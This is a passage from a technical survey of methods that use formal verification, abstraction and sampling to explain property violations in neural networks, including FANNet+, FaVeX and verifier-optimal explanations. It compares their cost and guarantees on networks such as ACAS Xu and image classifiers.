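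The extra speed also made it possible to correct an earlier explanation. FANNet had found no counterexample with positive noise at node i5 of the leukaemia network. FANNet+ collected many more counterexamples in the same time, and a few of them had positive noise at i5. The node is therefore less sensitive to positive noise than to negative noise, but not insensitive to it.

Merging states doesn't help with properties that cover a large range of inputs, because the property itself can then become too large to check. For these, Naseer and colleagues use random input segmentation:

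1. Let one input take any value in its range.
2. Divide the ranges of the other inputs into segments, choose a segment for each, and pick a random value inside it.
3. Run the model checker with those values fixed.
4. Repeat for every combination of segments, then let a different input vary.

With the settings for the first ACAS Xu property, each network needs 352 separate checks, which can run in parallel. The ACAS Xu networks have 13,305 parameters each, about 80 times as many as the networks FANNet could analyse.

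FANNet+ can't prove these properties because it tries only one value from each segment of the fixed inputs. It finds a violation, finds none or runs out of time. On the second property, it found violations in 34 of the 45 networks and reached the two-hour limit on the other 11. Reluplex found violations in 40 networks with the same limit. On the first property, FANNet+ timed out on all 45 networks, and neither Reluplex nor Marabou found any violation.

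Naseer and colleagues also report a violation of the fourth property in a network for which Reluplex and Marabou both found none, and say they confirmed it with Marabou's Python interface. The second value of the input they print is 3, an angle that the property restricts to between −0.06 and 0.06 radians. If the 3 is in degrees, it equals about 0.052 radians and is within that range. If not, the input lies outside the precondition and isn't a counterexample, so the units need to be settled before anyone tries to explain the violation.

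### Proving the explanation on a smaller network

Bassan and colleagues reduce the time per query by replacing the network with a smaller, abstract one. They look for neurons in the same layer that behave similarly on the inputs in question, such as sigmoid neurons that all output nearly 1. They remove these neurons and add the range of their possible contributions to the next layer's biases. The abstract network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output. Any set of inputs that is sufficient for the abstract network is therefore sufficient for the original.

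A failed proof on the abstract network doesn't show that an explanation is insufficient for the real one. For example, we can test whether x2 = 1 alone is sufficient for the violation in B when each input can move by at most 0.2. On these inputs, h1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and h2 between 0.1 and 0.7. Replacing h2 with its range gives a lowest output of 2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7, which would satisfy the limit of 1, so the proof fails. But h1 is lowest when x1 is lowest, and h2 is then at least 0.5. The real network never outputs less than 1.1 on these inputs, so x2 = 1 is sufficient. The proof fails because the range for h2 doesn't reflect that lowering x1 raises h2.

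The algorithm handles such failures by refinement, much as counterexample-guided model checkers do:

1. Free the next pixel and build an abstract network with 10% of the neurons.
2. If the verifier proves that the prediction can't change, drop the pixel.
3. If the proof fails, run the suspect input through the original network. If the prediction really changes, keep the pixel.
4. Otherwise, restore another 10% of the neurons and try again, up to the full network.

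In the example, the suspect input is (0.3, 1, 0.8), where the real output is 1.1. The violation persists, so the algorithm restores h2, and the proof succeeds. For later pixels, it starts from the level of detail that the previous proof needed.

Bassan and colleagues tested this on predictions, not violations. Abstraction reduced the average search time from 208 to 122 seconds on handwritten digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 on small photographs, and from 23,504 to 10,235 on traffic signs. The searches with and without abstraction produce the same final explanation if both finish. When both had to stop early, the search with abstraction had produced a smaller explanation. After 100 seconds on digits, its explanations averaged 204 pixels, against 409 for the standard search.

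A user can also stop at a coarser level and still have a valid explanation. On digits, using half the neurons throughout produced explanations averaging 286 pixels within the time limit, and using a tenth produced explanations averaging 507.

These results have two limits. First, the guarantee of minimality assumes that the verifier can settle every query on the full network, but a verifier that relies on relaxed bounds may fail to settle some, especially with sigmoid neurons. Second, the permitted changes were tiny. Each pixel in the photographs could change by only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one grey level, which is less than an ordinary image file can store. Even so, the explanations still contained an average of 308 of the 1,024 pixels at the time limit. Larger changes would make the proofs harder and the explanations bigger.

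### FaVeX: reusing work between queries

Consecutive queries in the deletion algorithm are nearly identical because each usually frees one more pixel. De Palma and colleagues' tool, FaVeX, uses this similarity in two ways.

After a proof by branch and bound, FaVeX saves the final list of cases and starts the next query from it, so the verifier doesn't have to work out again where to split. The verifier still has to compute new bounds for every case, because the newly freed pixel enlarges the set of inputs. A long list can waste time, so FaVeX discards lists above a chosen length.

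The second concerns the search for inputs that change the prediction. FaVeX begins each search with the input that came closest to doing so in the previous one, and varies only the newly freed pixel, from 128 starting points in parallel. To explain a violation, an engineer would start from the input with the lowest violation margin so far and look for one where the margin is zero or below.

Like VeriX+, FaVeX begins by testing pixels in batches, but it gives each batch only a tenth of the normal time limit. It also stops using batches once a single pixel fails its test, and tests the remaining pixels one at a time, because further large batches are unlikely to pass.

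De Palma and colleagues added these changes one by one to the batch method, using the same verifier throughout. On networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the average times were:

| Method | Traffic signs | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time | 688 s | 468 s |
| Batches | 477 s | 198 s |
| Batches, with saved cases | 275 s | 111 s |
| The same, with the restricted search | 55 s | 25 s |
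| FaVeX | 30 s | 14 s |

The explanations were almost the same size in every row. Most of the gain came from the restricted search, which replaces slow verifier calls with quick runs of the network.

The gains were smaller on larger convolutional networks. Saved cases no longer helped, probably because a split that works for one query is less likely to help the next when there are so many neurons to choose from. On the largest network, FaVeX took 4,447 seconds per digit, compared with 7,980 for testing pixels one at a time. For photographs, it took 6,533 seconds instead of 6,869, only 5% less.

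### Admitting what the verifier could not decide

On these networks, the verifier leaves many queries unanswered. The standard deletion algorithm keeps a pixel whenever its query is unanswered, so the explanation includes many pixels that may not matter, and the reader can't tell which of them do.

De Palma and colleagues propose verifier-optimal explanations, which divide the inputs into three groups. Invariants are inputs that the verifier has proved can vary together without changing the prediction. Counterfactuals are inputs for which it has found a change of prediction, and unknowns are inputs it could not decide. The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns, and holding both fixed guarantees the prediction.

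The main difference from the standard algorithm is that the unknowns stay free in later queries. With more inputs to change, the search can more easily find a change of prediction. The table compares the two kinds of explanation, both computed with FaVeX and a limit of 60 seconds per query.

| Network and images | Standard: size and time | Verifier-optimal: size and time | Counterfactuals found |
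|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, digits | 248, 2,690 s | 255, 613 s | 160 |
| 3 layers, photographs | 461, 8,984 s | 462, 1,151 s | 210 |
| 7 layers, digits | 452, 14,318 s | 457, 4,447 s | 207 |
| 7 layers, photographs | 731, 25,487 s | 733, 6,533 s | 467 |

The standard method found no counterfactuals on any of these networks, even after seven hours per image. Earlier methods could find optimal explanations for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU neurons, while the seven-layer network has about 230,000 activations and 17.2 million parameters. But the results for this network are averages over only three images. It was also trained in a way that makes verification easier, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to explain.

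De Palma and colleagues illustrate the new categories with a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine measurements. In the standard analysis, the verifier proved that the eighth measurement could vary freely while the seventh was held fixed after a timeout. In the new analysis, the seventh was labelled unknown and left free, and the eighth became a counterfactual. Changing the eighth can therefore change the prediction only in combination with other inputs, including the seventh. When explaining a violation, an engineer should look at every value that changed in the restored input, not just the pixel labelled a counterfactual.

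### Testing the inputs in a better order

VeriX+ orders its tests by a lower bound on the predicted class's score. FaVeX uses a lower bound on the difference between that score and the highest score among the other classes, which is closer to the violation margin.

On the traffic-sign network with 50 neurons per layer, replacing VeriX's feature order with FaVeX's, with everything else the same, reduced the average explanation from 852 features to 287 and the time from 117 seconds to 30. The VeriX+ order gave nearly the same size, 290 features. FaVeX's order had a larger advantage on photographs (204 features instead of 223), but the VeriX+ order gave the smallest explanations on digits. Sorting requires one bound computation per feature, and a graphics processor can run many of these at once.

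### Building only the states a policy reaches

For policies that act over time, the amount of computation depends on the number of states as well as the size of the network. COOL-MC builds only the states that the policy reaches, which for the bridges was less than a fifth of the full MDP. It runs the network once per state, so even a fairly large network adds little computation.

This saving depends on the policy, and it doesn't stop the state space from growing. A fourth bridge with ten condition levels could multiply the number of states by up to ten. An engineer still needs the full MDP to compute the lowest attainable failure probability or the risk each decision added.

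### How far verifiers reach

An explanation needs many queries, so a verifier can sometimes check a network that is too large to explain. VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, tests verifiers on individual queries, typically with a time limit of minutes for each. In recent years its benchmarks have ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and have included object detectors and vision transformers with two or three layers.

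Network size alone is a poor predictor of how hard a property is to check. Some VGG-16 properties allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves most neurons in a fixed state, while others allow changes to all 50,176 pixels. At 10 seconds per query, testing each pixel once would take almost six days, and queries with many free pixels would probably take much longer or never finish.

The digit and photograph networks that Bassan and colleagues use come from this competition. By the dimensions they list, the photograph network has about 4.2 million weights, nearly all in one layer. This is why De Palma and colleagues measure difficulty mainly by the number of activations. They describe even their largest networks as small compared with those in many real applications.

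These methods are much further from handling large language models. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 58,000 times as many as the largest network in the FaVeX experiments. The exact methods for ReLU networks can't handle its attention layers, and its inputs are discrete. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, letting just two tokens in a prompt vary gives 10 billion combinations. An engineer can still find a violation by testing, compute attribution scores for it, and check what happens when particular words change, but proving that a few words are sufficient for the violation is out of reach with these methods.

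### What sampling gives up

When proof is too expensive, an engineer can hold some inputs fixed, sample the others at random, and count how often the property still fails. Suppose that it fails on all N samples. Then, with confidence 1 − δ, the share of inputs that would restore the property is at most about

ln(1/δ) / N.

With 1,000 samples and 99% confidence, this is 0.46%. The network's size affects only the time for each run.

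Random sampling, unlike a verifier, can't support a claim about every input. At B, with x2 and x3 held at 1, the output is 1 + x1, so only x1 = 0 restores the property. Random sampling would practically never pick exactly that value, so it would report {x2, x3} as sufficient however many samples it took. A verifier finds x1 = 0 and correctly rejects the set. The sampled result also depends on how the engineer draws the samples. A bound for evenly spread inputs doesn't apply when an adversary chooses the inputs or when a deployed system receives inputs that are spread differently.

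Minimality also becomes less reliable, because holding more inputs fixed can make a violation less likely. With x2 = 1 and the other two inputs random, the property fails 62.5% of the time. Also fixing x1 at its value in B reduces this to 50%. Suppose an engineer accepts any set that produces the violation at least 60% of the time, and the deletion algorithm tests x3, then x1, then x2. It keeps x3, drops x1 and keeps x2. Once x1 is dropped, x3 could be dropped too, because x2 alone passes the threshold, but the algorithm doesn't test x3 again. One test per input, which is enough when each test is a proof, therefore no longer guarantees a minimal set.

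Explanations found by sampling often fail a strict check for sufficiency. Bassan and colleagues tested sets from Anchors and from SIS, another sampling method, on 100 images per dataset. Anchors' sets were truly sufficient for 25% of the digits, 3% of the photographs and 17% of the traffic signs. For SIS, the figures were 22%, 0% and 6%. Anchors took about a second or less per image. On the digits, SIS was slower than the method with proofs, taking 323 seconds per image compared with 122.

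For policies, the failure probability can be estimated by simulating many runs instead of model checking. Simulation needs no list of states, so it works for environments that are too large for Storm, but small differences and rare failures require a very large number of runs. Detecting with 99% confidence the drop from 3.547% to 3.542% after rounding the condition of bridge 1 would take roughly 180 million independent runs of each policy, whereas Storm computes both values from the model.

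A single input that restores the property, even one found by sampling, proves that a set is not sufficient. The most efficient approach is therefore to sample first and run the verifier only on the sets for which sampling finds no such input. FaVeX's restricted search saves time this way.

The table lists the main options, where n is the number of inputs. The results for sufficient sets and regions come from explaining predictions, so explaining violations may take more or less computation.

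| Kind of explanation | Checker calls after the first counterexample | Largest network reported | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores | none | any network that allows a backward pass | none about what produces the violation |
| Patterns in many counterexamples (FANNet+) | one per counterexample | 622 parameters; 13,305 for finding violations only | each counterexample violates the property in the model; nothing about those not found |
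| Smallest sufficient set | exponentially many in the worst case | one hidden layer of up to 20 neurons | sufficient, and no smaller set exists |
| Minimal sufficient set, with network abstraction | n, plus one per refinement | about 4.2 million weights | sufficient; minimal if the verifier settles every query |
| Verifier-optimal set (FaVeX) | at most about 2n | 230,000 activations, 17.2 million parameters | sufficient; the unknowns may be unnecessary |
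| Region of inputs from one proof | one | 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons, with some timeouts | holds for every input in the region |
| Altered policy, checked again | one per alteration | four hidden layers of 512 neurons, 27,856 states | failure probability computed from the full chain, for that model only |
| Sampled sufficient set | none | any network that runs | a limit on the share of exceptions, at a chosen confidence and for the sampled distribution |
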